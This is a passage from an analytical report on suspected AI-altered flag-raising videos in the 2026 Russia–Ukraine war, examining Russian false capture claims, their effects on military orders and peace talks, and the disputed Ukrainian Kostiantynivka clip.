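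"Grassroots" is an odd word for clips published on the official channel of a combined arms army, which consists of several brigades or divisions under a general. Someone with access to the channel chose to publish them, though that person may not have known they were fake. The army had failures to hide. ISW judged that it had become less effective since June and could manage only small infiltrations towards Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, whose Ukrainian corps was fighting it, said the Russian units were short of men and the soldiers feared their commanders.

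The 3rd Army Corps is a separate formation with a similar name. It or its regiments appear in three of the suspected videos from the summer, which were posted by the ministry, Southern Republic and the official channel of the 1442nd Regiment. The corps was also credited in the Druzhkivka clip that Katola reported on in November.

Two of the units are also connected to the July announcement about Kostiantynivka. The 1442nd Regiment belongs to the 6th Motorized Rifle Division, and the 1465th Regiment, which another suspected video mentions, belongs to the 4th Separate Motorized Rifle Brigade. An officer from each of these larger formations described the city's capture to Putin on 3 July. The suspected videos therefore supported units whose commanders had made claims directly to the president, though this does not show that either officer knew of a fake.

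Soldiers can evidently make such videos without a studio in Moscow. The state broadcaster RT reported in *Бойцы отряда БПЛА «Варяг» показали сделанный с помощью ИИ ролик* (2026) that members of the Varyag drone unit had sent it a clip they made with AI. They were open about using AI, and the clip was not a flag video.

### What the ministry and the generals did

The ministry may have posted the footage without knowing it was fake. Its press office receives a lot of material from the front, and a busy editor might pass on a bad clip without looking closely. This explanation is less plausible for Dobropillia than for a minor village, because the chief of the General Staff had just reported Dobropillia's capture to the president.

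The Dobropillia footage came out on the same day as that report. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta covered it at 19:55 in *Минобороны показало первые кадры из освобожденного Доброполья* (2026), which quotes the ministry's caption, "Dobropillia is ours!" Somebody therefore either had the footage ready before the announcement or produced it within hours. The timing suggests that the ministry coordinated the footage's release with the announcement, as it seems to have done with the ten Kostiantynivka videos on 3 July. It does not show who tampered with the footage or whether anyone at the ministry knew.

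A similar problem arises with Piskunivka, whose capture General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, announced on 27 August. ISW doesn't say whether the software-flagged scenes from the village appeared before or after his announcement. If they came first, they may have helped to persuade him or his staff, and if they came later, someone may have made them to support his claim. Gerasimov has reports and drone footage from his own forces, so he would not have needed Telegram to form a view.

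Public exposure has not made the ministry more cautious. It announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodyaz on 3 August, a week after Russian bloggers had ridiculed the clip of the oversized soldier. *Опубликованы кадры боев за Устиновку и Белый Колодезь* (2026), a report by the ministry's television channel, Zvezda, says the ministry also released a video of fighting for the village. On 23 November, two weeks after the Financial Times article, the weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Минобороны России показало новые кадры освобождения Доброполья* (2026) that the ministry had published new footage of the troops who had "liberated" Dobropillia. Either video may show real fighting, but the ministry was still defending its claims to have captured both places.

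The authorities could probably discourage the fakes if they wanted to, because they already punish bloggers for other things. According to ISW's May assessment, the Telegram channel Thirteenth claimed that a regiment had sent the channel's main administrator, Yegor Guzenko, to an assault unit before his broken legs had healed. Guzenko had criticised Putin's conduct of the war a few days earlier. The channel Voevoda Veshaet claimed that officials had arrested its administrator, a former helicopter pilot who had complained of censorship by the military command. Both accounts come from the men's own channels, though ISW sees the cases as part of a wider Kremlin effort to control pro-war commentary.

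ISW's September study does not mention the authorities punishing any blogger for posting a fake flag. Inventing a victory seems less risky for a blogger than reporting a defeat. Such tolerance would encourage the videos without anyone having to order them.

### Deadlines and "pretty reports"

Russian commanders also had strong reasons to exaggerate. They had missed deadlines for Victory Day and for Kostiantynivka, and Ukrainian officials said Moscow wanted all of Donetsk Oblast by the end of 2026. Sources familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs at any cost encouraged field commanders to invent captures.

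Failure can end a Russian commander's career. In January 2026 the Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard announced that Russia had dismissed Lieutenant General Sukhrab Akhmedov, who led a large force of naval infantry near Dobropillia. benborges.xyz's *Russia dismisses two generals after failed assaults on the Dobropillya axis* (2026) repeats the announcement and adds that Lieutenant General Sergei Milchakov of the 51st Combined Arms Army had lost his post earlier. Both held the title Hero of Russia, which Akhmedov had received the previous summer. The Azov Corps was fighting Akhmedov's troops, so it had an interest in presenting his removal as a punishment for defeat.

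Russian commanders also investigate failures lower in the chain of command. Ukraine's 16th Army Corps reported that same month that Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, commander of the Northern Grouping, had appointed a commission to find out why his forces were making so little progress near Vovchansk. If the report is correct, officers of the 127th Regiment, which fought in that area, had good reason to want a success by July, when the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip appeared.

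Long before anyone made AI flag videos, milbloggers had a sarcastic name for the false reports that result from this pressure. They call them "pretty reports", or "beautiful reports" in some translations, meaning untrue accounts of the fighting that look good to a superior. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) describes a prominent milblogger using the phrase about Gerasimov's own claims. At the time, Putin and his generals were still insisting that Russia had taken Kupiansk in November 2025, despite video evidence and Russian reports to the contrary.

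Such complaints were common that winter. In December, when Ukrainian gains near Kupiansk had become hard to deny, milbloggers accused the military of misleading the country's leaders, according to Euromaidan Press. RBC-Ukraine's *ISW explains Russian talk of Ukrainian 'counteroffensive' and real motive behind claims* (2026) mentions numerous complaints by milbloggers that commanders were systematically adjusting their reports to satisfy their superiors.

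The bloggers share some of the blame. RBC-Ukraine's article also reports ISW's view that milbloggers had overstated recent Russian gains and were now talking about a Ukrainian "counteroffensive" to excuse Russian forces. A blogger who has announced the capture of a village has to explain why Ukrainian soldiers later appear there, and claiming a counteroffensive is less embarrassing than admitting the report was false.

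The Financial Times's source described how a colonel's boast was passed up to the commander-in-chief, and remarked that "Stalin shot people for doing this". But the threat of punishment is also part of the problem. A colonel who reports a capture pleases a general who has the same deadline, and the general passes the good news on. Anyone who later corrects the report has to admit both that the attack failed and that the report was false. Once the claim has reached Putin, a correction would embarrass everyone who repeated it.

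This may explain why such crude videos could work inside the army. A general who doubted that the 36th Brigade was 10 kilometres beyond the front could send a reconnaissance drone to look. The video only has to satisfy a superior who would rather not check, or give that superior something to show their own commander. There is no public evidence that the Russian command requires a video before it accepts a report, though Bakulin said in June that Russian commanders were looking for evidence to support their claim to Kostiantynivka.

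With AI, a commander could fake a video of a territorial gain and no longer had to send soldiers on a raid that would probably kill them.

False reports may well be reaching Putin. In December 2025, sources told the Financial Times that confidants regularly warned him that the war was becoming a drag on the economy. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) contrasts the officials who manage the economy with a "pervasive culture of lying" in the military. Lister (2026), in *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*, reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe also believes Putin receives misleading assessments of the fighting.

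If so, Putin is probably not directing every false claim. But he may be deceived about some villages and deliberately exaggerate about others. He also has a reputation to protect. The day after the Bilyi Kolodyaz clip appeared, ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 28, 2026* (2026) reported that he was trying to present himself as well informed about the front while milbloggers complained that commanders were lying about their advances.

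### The reported dismissals

The best evidence against central direction would be proof that the command punishes officers for faking videos. There are two reports of such punishment, but neither is well sourced.

In July, Nikiforov reportedly dismissed the commander of the 127th Regiment and the commander of its 1st Battalion over the Bilyi Kolodyaz footage. ISW's only source for this is a Telegram channel that covers the Northern Grouping. ISW first states as fact that Russian commanders "have punished subordinates" for using such footage, and only afterwards makes clear that this is one source's claim.

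It is also uncertain whether the officers were responsible for the fake. The milblogger Anatoly Radov said that someone altered footage taken from a private chat. If he was right, a blogger or other outsider may have added the giant soldier, and Nikiforov may have dismissed two officers for a video they had not faked. The regiment could still have falsely reported the village as captured.

According to the anonymous site Командиры Провала, Nikiforov repeated the claim in October, saying that his forces had taken Bilyi Kolodyaz in the first stage of an operation called Bear's Corner. If the dismissals happened, he had already punished two officers over the proof they offered for it. On 24 October a Ukrainian military spokesman, Viktor Trehubov, listed the village among those that Russian troops were still trying to reach.

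On December 5, the military analyst Rob Lee said the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander in the Central Grouping, the force fighting around Dobropillia. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”*, the officer had presented AI-altered videos as evidence of advances that never happened. The article does not name him or his regiment. Russian military officials had not commented, and ISW, which repeated the report, could not verify it.

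Lee's report is somewhat more credible than July's because it comes from a named analyst with a reputation to lose. But outsiders have less to check because they don't know the officer's name or the village.

Most of the known videos appeared on public Telegram channels, where their makers might have wanted only to impress readers, but this commander reportedly used his to deceive his superiors. If Lee is right, the case would be the most direct evidence so far that AI footage has entered the army's internal reporting, at least at the level just above a regiment. It would also mean that those superiors had not ordered the deception, or at least did not want to appear to have ordered it.

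The two reports involve three officers, none above regimental command. The New Voice of Ukraine writes that ISW could not tell whether the December dismissal, if it happened, was part of an effort to stop the lying or an isolated case. The ministry has not withdrawn its claims to Bilyi Kolodyaz and Dobropillia, which makes a serious effort less likely. A command that wanted honest reports would have withdrawn them and asked how they got past the generals. Dismissing a regiment commander is much easier, particularly after the video has been ridiculed.

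## What have the false claims done to Russian orders, public opinion and peace talks?

Russian officers' false reports of captures most endanger the soldiers who receive the next orders. Russian bloggers, an outside analyst and a source close to the Kremlin all say false reports have led to avoidable deaths, but none of them links a particular failed attack to an AI-altered video.

### Orders based on ground that Russia does not hold

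The Financial Times's anonymous source said troops had taken a settlement and left it before news of its capture reached Putin. The next orders, McHardy quotes the source as saying, were "based on us holding it and trying to take the next one". The source blamed this for huge losses on both sides.

If a battalion falsely reports that it has taken a village and headquarters orders it to attack the next one, the assault group has to start from its real position and cross the first village, where Ukrainian soldiers remain. A ten-kilometre error on the map adds about two hours at an ordinary walking pace, all within reach of Ukrainian drones. An order to hold the village can be just as deadly, because reinforcements sent to join the supposed garrison will walk into Ukrainian positions.

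False reports could also deprive the attackers of fire support. Gunners try not to shell places where they think their own infantry is, so a false claim of capture may protect the Ukrainian defenders of the first village while Russian artillery fires at the second. This is an inference from how armies normally coordinate their fire, and the source's published quotations do not mention missing artillery support.

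A Russian milblogger who writes as "Admin" gave the most direct account of AI footage misleading a headquarters. The British military historian Chris Owen publicised the post on 21 October, and Rydman (2026) summarised it for the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn*. Admin described the usual method, in which AI adds a soldier to real drone footage, and said the false report can start at a battalion. The regiment's commander passes it up without knowing it is false. Headquarters then plans as if Russia held the area, and the soldiers it sends there get beaten.

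The blogger Admin also admitted to having been fooled into reposting an official announcement that Russian forces had taken a village. While the official channel continued to announce a victory, soldiers at the front then wrote to the blogger to say that Ukrainian troops were still there.

As a supporter of the invasion, Admin had little reason to invent the story. But Rydman's summary does not give the village, unit or date of any attack that failed this way, so outsiders cannot check whether the story describes one case, several, or a pattern Admin had heard about from others.

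Rob Lee, the analyst who reported the dismissal of a regiment commander in December, is a senior fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank. *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?* (Kirichenko, 2026) quotes him as saying that Russian commanders have maps showing their forces 10 to 15 kilometres ahead of their real positions. Some public Russian claims, such as those about the 36th Brigade's captures and Oleksandrivka, were wrong by similar distances. If Lee is right, some commanders may be planning with maps about as inaccurate as the Defence Ministry's announcements.

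Kirichenko says commanders respond by committing more troops to ground they have already claimed, or by sending soldiers to hold up a flag for a photograph. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin described the first response at Kostiantynivka in June. Lee says Ukraine has inflicted "heavy losses" on units that send soldiers on flag-raising missions. An AI-altered video can spare soldiers these missions, but if a headquarters believes it and orders a larger attack, many more may die. Neither Lee nor Admin gives figures to show which effect is greater.

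### Complaints near Lyman and beyond

Russian bloggers raged at false reports from the front as Ukrainian forces advanced near Lyman, according to a headline in The New Voice of Ukraine. Kyiv says its offensive there, Operation Vivaldi, retook 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026) links to another article whose headline lists "Russian lies", stealth infantry and ground robots among the things that fuelled the Lyman offensive. False reports could plausibly help an attacker, because if Russian maps put the front too far forward, the places Ukraine is about to attack look like a safe rear area that needs few defenders. But Ukraine has an interest in telling the story this way, and neither headline mentions AI.

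On 14 November a prominent Russian milblogger complained that officers in several sectors routinely described limited assaults and reconnaissance attacks as the capture of whole settlements, The New Voice of Ukraine reported, citing an ISW bulletin. The blogger said that the reports became more exaggerated at each level of command, and that officials had announced the capture of the same settlements more than once and left out successful Ukrainian counterattacks.

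The repeated announcements are the easiest part of this to check. If an army announces the capture of the same village twice, either the first announcement was false or the army lost the village in between and did not say so. Either way, anyone planning from the announcements alone would have been wrong for a time about who held the village. ISW concluded that Russia's senior command probably has a badly distorted view of the front.

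These accounts each supply part of a path from an AI video to a lost battle.

| Account | AI footage | Effect on command | Losses | Place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times source | Not mentioned | New orders assume the ground is held | Huge, on both sides | None |
| Admin | Yes | Headquarters plans from the false report | Yes, no number given | None |
| Lee, on flag raids | No, real soldiers | Not stated | Heavy | None |
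| Lee, on the dismissed commander | Yes | Officer reportedly removed | None reported | Dobropillia area |

Only Admin connects all the steps, but without details that others could verify. The case near Dobropillia would be the best to investigate, because it involves a specific officer and videos reportedly presented as evidence of advances. An investigator would need the clip, the report that came with it, the order that followed and a record of what happened to the soldiers. Captured documents or prisoner interviews might supply the report and the order.

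Total casualty figures don't show whether false reports increased Russian losses. Ukraine put those losses at 68,104 in November, according to Kirichenko, about a quarter more than in October. False reports may have contributed, but so may Ukrainian counteroffensives, better drones or simply more Russian assaults. Nobody has published a count of suspected videos for those months, so it is unclear whether the number of videos rose along with losses.

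### Mockery and belief

Russian bloggers complained about AI fakes well before they began to joke about "neural flag-sticking". Ukrinform's *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'* describes how Russian state media responded to Putin's press conference of 27 November 2025 by spreading claims that Ukrainian soldiers were deserting and surrendering en masse and that Russian forces would soon drive on Kyiv. A milblogger with ties to the Kremlin accused state media of inventing some territorial successes, using AI to fake videos of Ukrainians surrendering, and deliberately targeting people on social media.

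Some pro-war bloggers condemned the official claims of 16 October 2026 as an "outright disgrace", while others reposted them and pointedly declined to comment, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. Those who declined may have doubted the claims and feared punishment, or they may have been waiting for better information.

The ridicule is good evidence that the crudest videos failed to convince people who follow the war closely. They can compare a clip with maps and ask soldiers near the village what is happening, which people who see the same footage on state television usually can't do. Bloggers also tend to ridicule the worst fakes, such as the giant at Bilyi Kolodyaz, so their reaction is weak evidence about videos good enough to escape notice.

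It is unclear how many people saw the videos. Telegram shows view counts on posts in public channels, but ISW does not report them in its study, and the main summaries of the Financial Times article give no view counts either. Even a complete total would not measure how many people believed the videos, because it would include viewers such as Ukrainian analysts checking them for faulty shadows.

Neither ISW's study nor those summaries report a test of whether the clips changed anyone's beliefs. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a written claim of capture alone, the claim with an AI-altered video, or the claim with a real flag video. They could ask each group who holds the village, and ask again after exposing the fake. The group without a video would be essential, because most Russians also hear about a capture from the president or state media. If that group were as likely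 to believe the claim as the group shown the altered video, the video would not have made the claim more convincing.

Dara Massicot's view that the Kremlin faces no domestic pressure to correct its claims seems consistent with the bloggers' complaints. The ministry stood by its claims to Bilyi Kolodyaz and Dobropillia despite the ridicule, so the complaints do not seem to have harmed it much. Massicot was describing pressure on the Kremlin, not whether Russians believe it. Many Russians may doubt the announcements but have no way to make the government correct them.

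### Claims made to Washington

The Kremlin was already exaggerating its gains before the first reported AI flag footage appeared in May 2026. In February Sergei Rudskoy, who heads the General Staff's main operations directorate, claimed that Russia had taken 900 square kilometres and 42 settlements since the start of the year. ISW counted 572 square kilometres and 19 settlements, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's 'big wins' on the front are fake, ISW reveals real numbers* (2026). Russia also claimed more than half of Kostiantynivka, but ISW found that Russian forces had advanced in only about 7 per cent of the city. ISW thought such claims were meant to persuade Western countries to stop supporting Ukraine.

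Rudskoy's total for captured land was about 1.6 times ISW's. By early July, Putin's total for the year was nearly five times ISW's estimate, while the number of settlements Russia claimed had stayed at roughly twice ISW's count. The exaggeration of area grew in the same months that AI flag videos became regular, but the videos did not necessarily cause it. The advance was slowing, so anyone who wanted the total to keep rising had to invent more of it.

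In a call with Trump on 4 July, Putin emphasised Russia's claim to have seized Kostiantynivka, according to his aide Yuri Ushakov, whose account ISW cites. Ushakov also said that Ukraine's European partners misunderstood the state of the front. Suspected AI-altered videos from the city were circulating at the time, but nothing in ISW's summary of the call suggests that Putin mentioned them.

ISW argues that the Kremlin used the claimed capture to shape the Trump administration's view of the war. The call is good evidence that Putin tried, if Ushakov described it accurately, but ISW offers no evidence on whether Trump believed him. A president's false claim can be persuasive over the phone without a video, though the videos could have helped afterwards if officials or journalists looked for signs that Russian soldiers were in the city.

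### The footage from Oleksandrivka

Voin DV's montage of 14 August used suspected AI footage to deny a Russian defeat. Zelensky had just announced the liberation of 26 settlements around Oleksandrivka, and ISW had measured about 627 square kilometres of regained land there and in the neighbouring sector. The montage showed six villages in scenes that software flagged as suspected AI, and other scenes showed five more liberated settlements. If all eleven were on Zelensky's list, the video contradicted more than two-fifths of it.

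Ukraine's success was awkward for Putin, whose plan for winning the war, as ISW describes it, is for Russian forces to keep advancing until Ukraine is exhausted and Western governments give up. An offensive that takes back 26 settlements suggests that Russia cannot keep the ground it captures. A video denying the defeat could therefore be useful to Russia even if it only made viewers think that nobody could know which side's claims were true.

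The montage was soon challenged, as 24 Kanal was reporting ISW's suspicions about footage from the area by 16 August. Russian sources have also denied Ukrainian gains without using AI. According to a headline linked by The New Voice of Ukraine, ISW found that they published old videos to deny that Ukraine had liberated frontline settlements. The article's web address dates the clips to 2025.

Ukraine can answer false claims with its own footage. In September Putin said Russian forces had captured Sviatohirsk, a small city in northern Donetsk Oblast. Within days, according to Kirichenko, Kyiv released footage from inside the city showing Sviatohirsk was under Ukrainian control and well behind the front.

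### What the negotiators heard

Putin spoke to Trump again on 8 September. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, ISW thought Putin was trying to persuade Trump to accept a distorted picture of the battlefield and put more pressure on Ukraine. In October, Putin met Trump's special envoy, Steve Witkoff, in Saint Petersburg. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin fed Steve Witkoff false front picture to claim fake strategic initiative* (2026), Ushakov said Putin had given Witkoff an "objective picture" of the front, where Russia had "full strategic initiative". ISW replied that Ukrainian forces had liberated about 1,080 square kilometres since the start of the year.

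The clearest test came at talks between Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin, led the Russian side, and Rustem Umerov, head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, led the Ukrainian one. Meduza's *Zelensky says Russian delegation claimed to control parts of Donbas* (2026) reports Zelensky's account of what his negotiators told him. They said Russian military and intelligence officers had insisted "in all seriousness" that they had taken half of the Donbas territory Ukraine still held. The Ukrainians answered that they had videos, photographs and other evidence to the contrary.

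The claim of half matches a number that Putin had given in public. In October he said Ukraine still controlled 2,748 square kilometres of Donetsk Oblast, almost exactly half of ISW's figure. Nearly all of the Donbas that Ukraine still holds is in that oblast, so the Russian delegation seems to have used the command's October totals in the talks.

That makes it unlikely that the videos were important in the talks. A few altered clips from particular villages could not account for more than 2,700 square kilometres. The published accounts of the Abu Dhabi talks do not mention Russian flag videos, and in Zelensky's account the Ukrainians offered the visual evidence. Ushakov's reported statements about the July call and the October meeting do not mention any footage either. The videos may still have affected the totals indirectly, if officers used them to get false captures accepted and a staff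 in Moscow then added up the results. Lee's report about the regiment commander near Dobropillia suggests this could have happened, but nobody has shown that it did.

It is also unclear whether the Russian negotiators believed what they said. Zelensky said they did, and that Putin "lives in a different reality". Lee also thinks Putin probably believes the front is in better shape than it is. ISW puts more weight on deliberate deception. Negotiators often defend numbers they privately doubt, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether an officer was sincere or following firm instructions.

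According to Zelensky, the American officials confirmed Ukraine's assessment. If so, the Russian claims did not persuade the people they were most likely meant to influence. But this is one side's account of a closed meeting. ISW's statement that the Americans rejected the claims appears to rely on the same account, judging by a summary of ISW's 11 November assessment on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. The United States also has its own satellites and intelligence services, so its negotiators did not have to rely on videos from either side.

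### Why a false front line matters in the talks

Russian officials often say that a settlement must reflect the "realities on the ground". ISW argued in its 11 November assessment that Moscow wants its invented front line to be the starting point for bargaining over territory. Four days later, according to The New Voice of Ukraine, the institute cited Abu Dhabi as the latest case of Putin and his generals using "pretty reports" to push their maximal territorial demands.

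Russia would benefit if negotiators accepted Putin's October figure, because its demand for the rest of Donetsk Oblast would appear to cover only about half as much land as it does. Russia could also present the handover as a way to avoid a few more weeks of fighting. Zelensky expected Putin to tell the Americans that he needed only another month or two to occupy the rest of eastern Ukraine.

ISW inferred the Kremlin's aim, though the statements in Abu Dhabi fit its account well. It also predicted that Russia would claim many more advances in the winter of 2026–27 and the following spring, far beyond what its troops could take or hold, while long-range strikes wore down Ukrainian society and Western support. Putin could then insist on the claimed line in a final settlement.

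The talks had not reached that point in November. The New York Times had reported beforehand that the delegations would not even discuss a ceasefire, according to a headline carried by UNN. The delegations ended the second day by agreeing to a large prisoner exchange, Vivdych (2026) reported for Euromaidan Press in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*. The American envoys were due to meet Putin in Moscow next and then Zelensky in Dublin.

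## Has Ukraine been accused of the same, and how can such charges be tested?

On 18 July 2026, two weeks after Putin announced the fall of Kostiantynivka, Ukraine's 425th Separate Assault Regiment (Skelia, or Skala in Russian) published a flag video from the city. The regiment wrote on Telegram that its soldiers had cleared the city and raised the flag, and that Ukraine controlled it. The Ukrainian portal bigmir)net quoted the post in *Скеля заявляє про контроль над Костянтинівкою* (2026).

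Russia's Defence Ministry replied the same afternoon that AI had generated the video. The Ukrainian site DSnews had reported the clip at 14:56, and Russian media were carrying the accusation by 16:27. That hour and a half was enough time to notice a visible error, such as a giant soldier, but not to do much forensic work.

According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны раскрыло фейк о поднятии флага Украины в Константиновке* (2026), the ministry gave several reasons for calling the video fake. It said that a figure in a window moved unnaturally, the flag behaved oddly, and the soldiers stood still and kept their mouths shut while supposedly speaking. It also said that their uniforms were too clean for combat and that someone had deliberately lowered the picture quality.

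### The ministry's grounds

| Ground | Evidence of AI? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in the window moves unnaturally | Yes, if someone identifies a specific fault | Compression, low frame rate |
| Flag behaves oddly | Yes, if someone identifies a specific fault | Compression, a draught, stiff cloth |
| Soldiers stand still with mouths shut | Weak | A recorded voice laid over a photograph or silent footage |
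| Uniforms too clean | No | Fresh clothes, a staged scene |
| Quality deliberately lowered | Weak | Telegram's compression, a poor connection, hiding details from the enemy |

The first two grounds are the kind of evidence analysts use against Russian clips. But "unnatural" is only an impression until someone names a specific fault, as Ruslan Leviev did with the flag at Dobropillia. As quoted by Russian media, the ministry named no such fault, gave no measurement or software result, and did not mention the errors hardest to explain innocently, such as a soldier of impossible size or one who vanishes.

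The soldiers' closed mouths suggest that they were not speaking when they were filmed. That is a fair reason to doubt the soundtrack, but an editor can put a recorded statement over a picture without AI. Ukrainian media also say the men posed for photographs with the flag, and a still photograph in the video would explain both the closed mouths and the lack of movement. Recent video generators can produce speech with matching lip movements, so still lips are better evidence of ordinary editing than of AI.

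Clean uniforms are not evidence of AI, because a generator can produce a dirty uniform as easily as a clean one. At most, they suggest that the men dressed for the camera or had not just been fighting. Poor quality can hide the traces of a fake, but the ministry did not explain how it knew that anyone had lowered the quality on purpose. If poor quality were enough to raise suspicion, the ministry's own flag footage from Kupiansk in 2025 would also be suspect.

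Russian officials also combined two different accusations. RT reported that the ministry called the video both staged and AI-generated. *ВСУ уличили в публикации созданных ИИ фейков о Константиновке* (Lenta.ru, 2026) quotes a statement in which the press service of Russia's Southern Grouping of Forces used both descriptions. A staged video requires real people and a real camera, which a wholly AI-generated one does not. Someone could stage a scene and then alter it with AI, but the ministry said that AI had generated the material.

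### Two prisoners

The next day the ministry announced that Russian troops had captured two "flag-stickers" from the same regiment. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported the ministry's claim that they had been heading into Kostiantynivka to film a video suggesting that Ukrainian troops were still there. Russia's 4th Separate Motorized Rifle Brigade published footage in which the two men hold Ukrainian flags bearing portraits of Zelensky and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. They give their names, say that their comrades are dead, throw down the flags and take up a Russian one.

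That announcement fits badly with the charge of AI generation but fits an earlier Russian statement. On 13 July the Southern Grouping said that Ukrainian soldiers had orders to get into the city at any cost and film a staged video there, according to *В Константиновке поймали несколько боевиков ВСУ* (2026), a report by Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site. The Southern Grouping was therefore expecting real soldiers to do the filming. By late on 19 July, Vesti was calling the previous day's clip a "staged video" and no longer mentioned AI.

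The ministry's two statements could both be true if Russian troops caught the men before they filmed anything and the regiment then faked the video. But according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026), the 4th Brigade claimed that its prisoners were the two men who had filmed themselves with Ukrainian flags in the House of Culture, in the west of the city, on 18 July. If so, the brigade confirmed that Ukrainian soldiers had been inside the building. It had a strong reason not to, because one of its officers had helped describe the city's capture to Putin two weeks earlier.

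KiberBoroshno, a Ukrainian group that works from public sources, compared the two videos and concluded that the same men appear in both, DSnews reported. The group supports Ukraine, but it asked whether the captured men's task had been justified or had served only to produce a media effect in support of the commander-in-chief, so it was not defending the regiment.

ISW said it had reason to believe that the brigade's footage was itself AI-altered, which complicates this comparison. Someone could use the Ukrainian clip to generate a second video of the same men, and matching faces would then prove nothing. ISW did not say which part of the footage it suspected. The brigade had also filmed a Russian flag in the House of Culture, and someone may have altered that scene but not the footage of the prisoners.

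The regiment's reply makes it very unlikely that the capture was invented. On 20 July it said it was still establishing the circumstances, but it also called the capture of its comrades extremely painful news and said it was glad they were alive, according to 24 Kanal. DSnews did not count this as formal confirmation, but ISW did, as did *У «Скелі» підтвердили інформацію про полон бійців полку у Костянтинівці* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Texty. The regiment did not answer the AI charge in the quoted parts of its statement. It declined to give details of the operation and argued that showing prisoners on camera proved neither that Russia had taken the city nor that the regiment had been defeated.

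The prisoners' statements on camera are weak evidence because the men were speaking under the control of the army that published the video. The Geneva Conventions require captors to protect prisoners from public curiosity. More useful evidence is that both armies eventually treated these men as real soldiers who had gone into Kostiantynivka with flags.

### The video and the claim

It is therefore very unlikely that AI generated the whole Ukrainian video. A scene could still have been altered, particularly the one with the figure in the window, because nobody has published a frame-by-frame analysis or the original file. Identifying the building does not rule out alteration, for the same reason as with the Russian clips.

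The evidence for the regiment's claim about the city is much weaker than the evidence for its video. Russian soldiers captured two of the men within about a day of the announcement that Ukraine had cleared Kostiantynivka. According to DSnews, Syrskyi himself said that 145 Russian soldiers had gathered in the city and that his troops were still searching for them. ISW had not seen enough evidence that Ukraine controlled the whole city, and it still thought that Russian soldiers had infiltrated much of it without controlling many of the areas they had entered.

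This is close to what Russia did at Kupiansk in September 2025. Russia's claim to Kostiantynivka was also false, but that does not prove Ukraine's claim. Each army could reach parts of the city but could not keep the other out.

ISW treated the two videos unevenly. It described the Ukrainian clip as footage of soldiers in the House of Culture without discussing the AI charge. It called the Russian clip AI-altered without publishing its reasons, so its judgement is even harder to check than the ministry's. ISW's September study, which covers July, does not discuss the episode.

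The study examined only Russian sources, so its count of 35 suspected videos does not measure how often Ukrainian units alter footage to claim ground. Ukrainian units have some of the same motives, since a regiment can win credit for a recaptured city, and false reporting has occurred inside the Ukrainian army too. Those motives are a reason to check Ukrainian flag videos as carefully as Russian ones, but not evidence that any particular video is fake.

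The ministry made its accusation in July, almost two months before ISW's study and almost four months before the Financial Times article, so it wasn't replying to their findings about Russia's own videos either. After that article, the ministry repeated its claim by releasing more footage of the troops it credited with taking Dobropillia. New footage can't show why a flag in the old footage appears to change edges, but the unedited drone recording might.

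### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). The advantage grows as the public learns more about fakes, so campaigns that warn people about AI video can make such denials more believable.

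An army that uses faked videos could benefit twice, first from viewers who believe them and then from the doubt they cast on the other side's real footage. The ministry's charge of 18 July would be an example of the second benefit if the Ukrainian video is genuine and officials knew it. Officials may instead have concluded too quickly that the clip was fake, because it looked strange and came from a city they believed their troops held. That mistake would still mislead viewers.

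The main experimental evidence comes from American politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals or watched video of them, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as false. Some responses stressed that nobody could tell what was true any more, and others blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

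Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when the scandal came from a written report, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They were largely ineffective when it came from video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

These results suggest that video is harder to deny than text, but they may not apply well to a video of a flag in a window. The participants were watching politicians whose faces and voices they might know, while few viewers of a flag video could recognise the soldier. The experiments also predate the public release of OpenAI's Sora. People who have since seen many realistic AI videos may be more willing to believe that a real one is fake.

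*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, 2020) tested a fake video of Barack Obama on British participants. The video was more likely to leave them uncertain than to deceive them, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. John Twomey and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 5,000 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real footage fake. Their sample included only people already discussing deepfakes, so it does not show how common such doubts were among everyone else.

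Ukraine could also benefit from the liar's dividend. A Ukrainian officer who has lost a street could call genuine footage of Russian soldiers there an AI fake, and many people would now believe the claim. In June, Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin instead accepted that the 4th Brigade's flag video from Kostiantynivka showed real soldiers.

### What could settle a disputed clip

The original file from the phone or drone would be the most useful single piece of evidence. Because Telegram has not compressed it, an examiner can compare its sensor noise with that of other recordings from the same device, and a detector would have more detail to analyze. The date and location stored in the file are weaker evidence because people can edit them.

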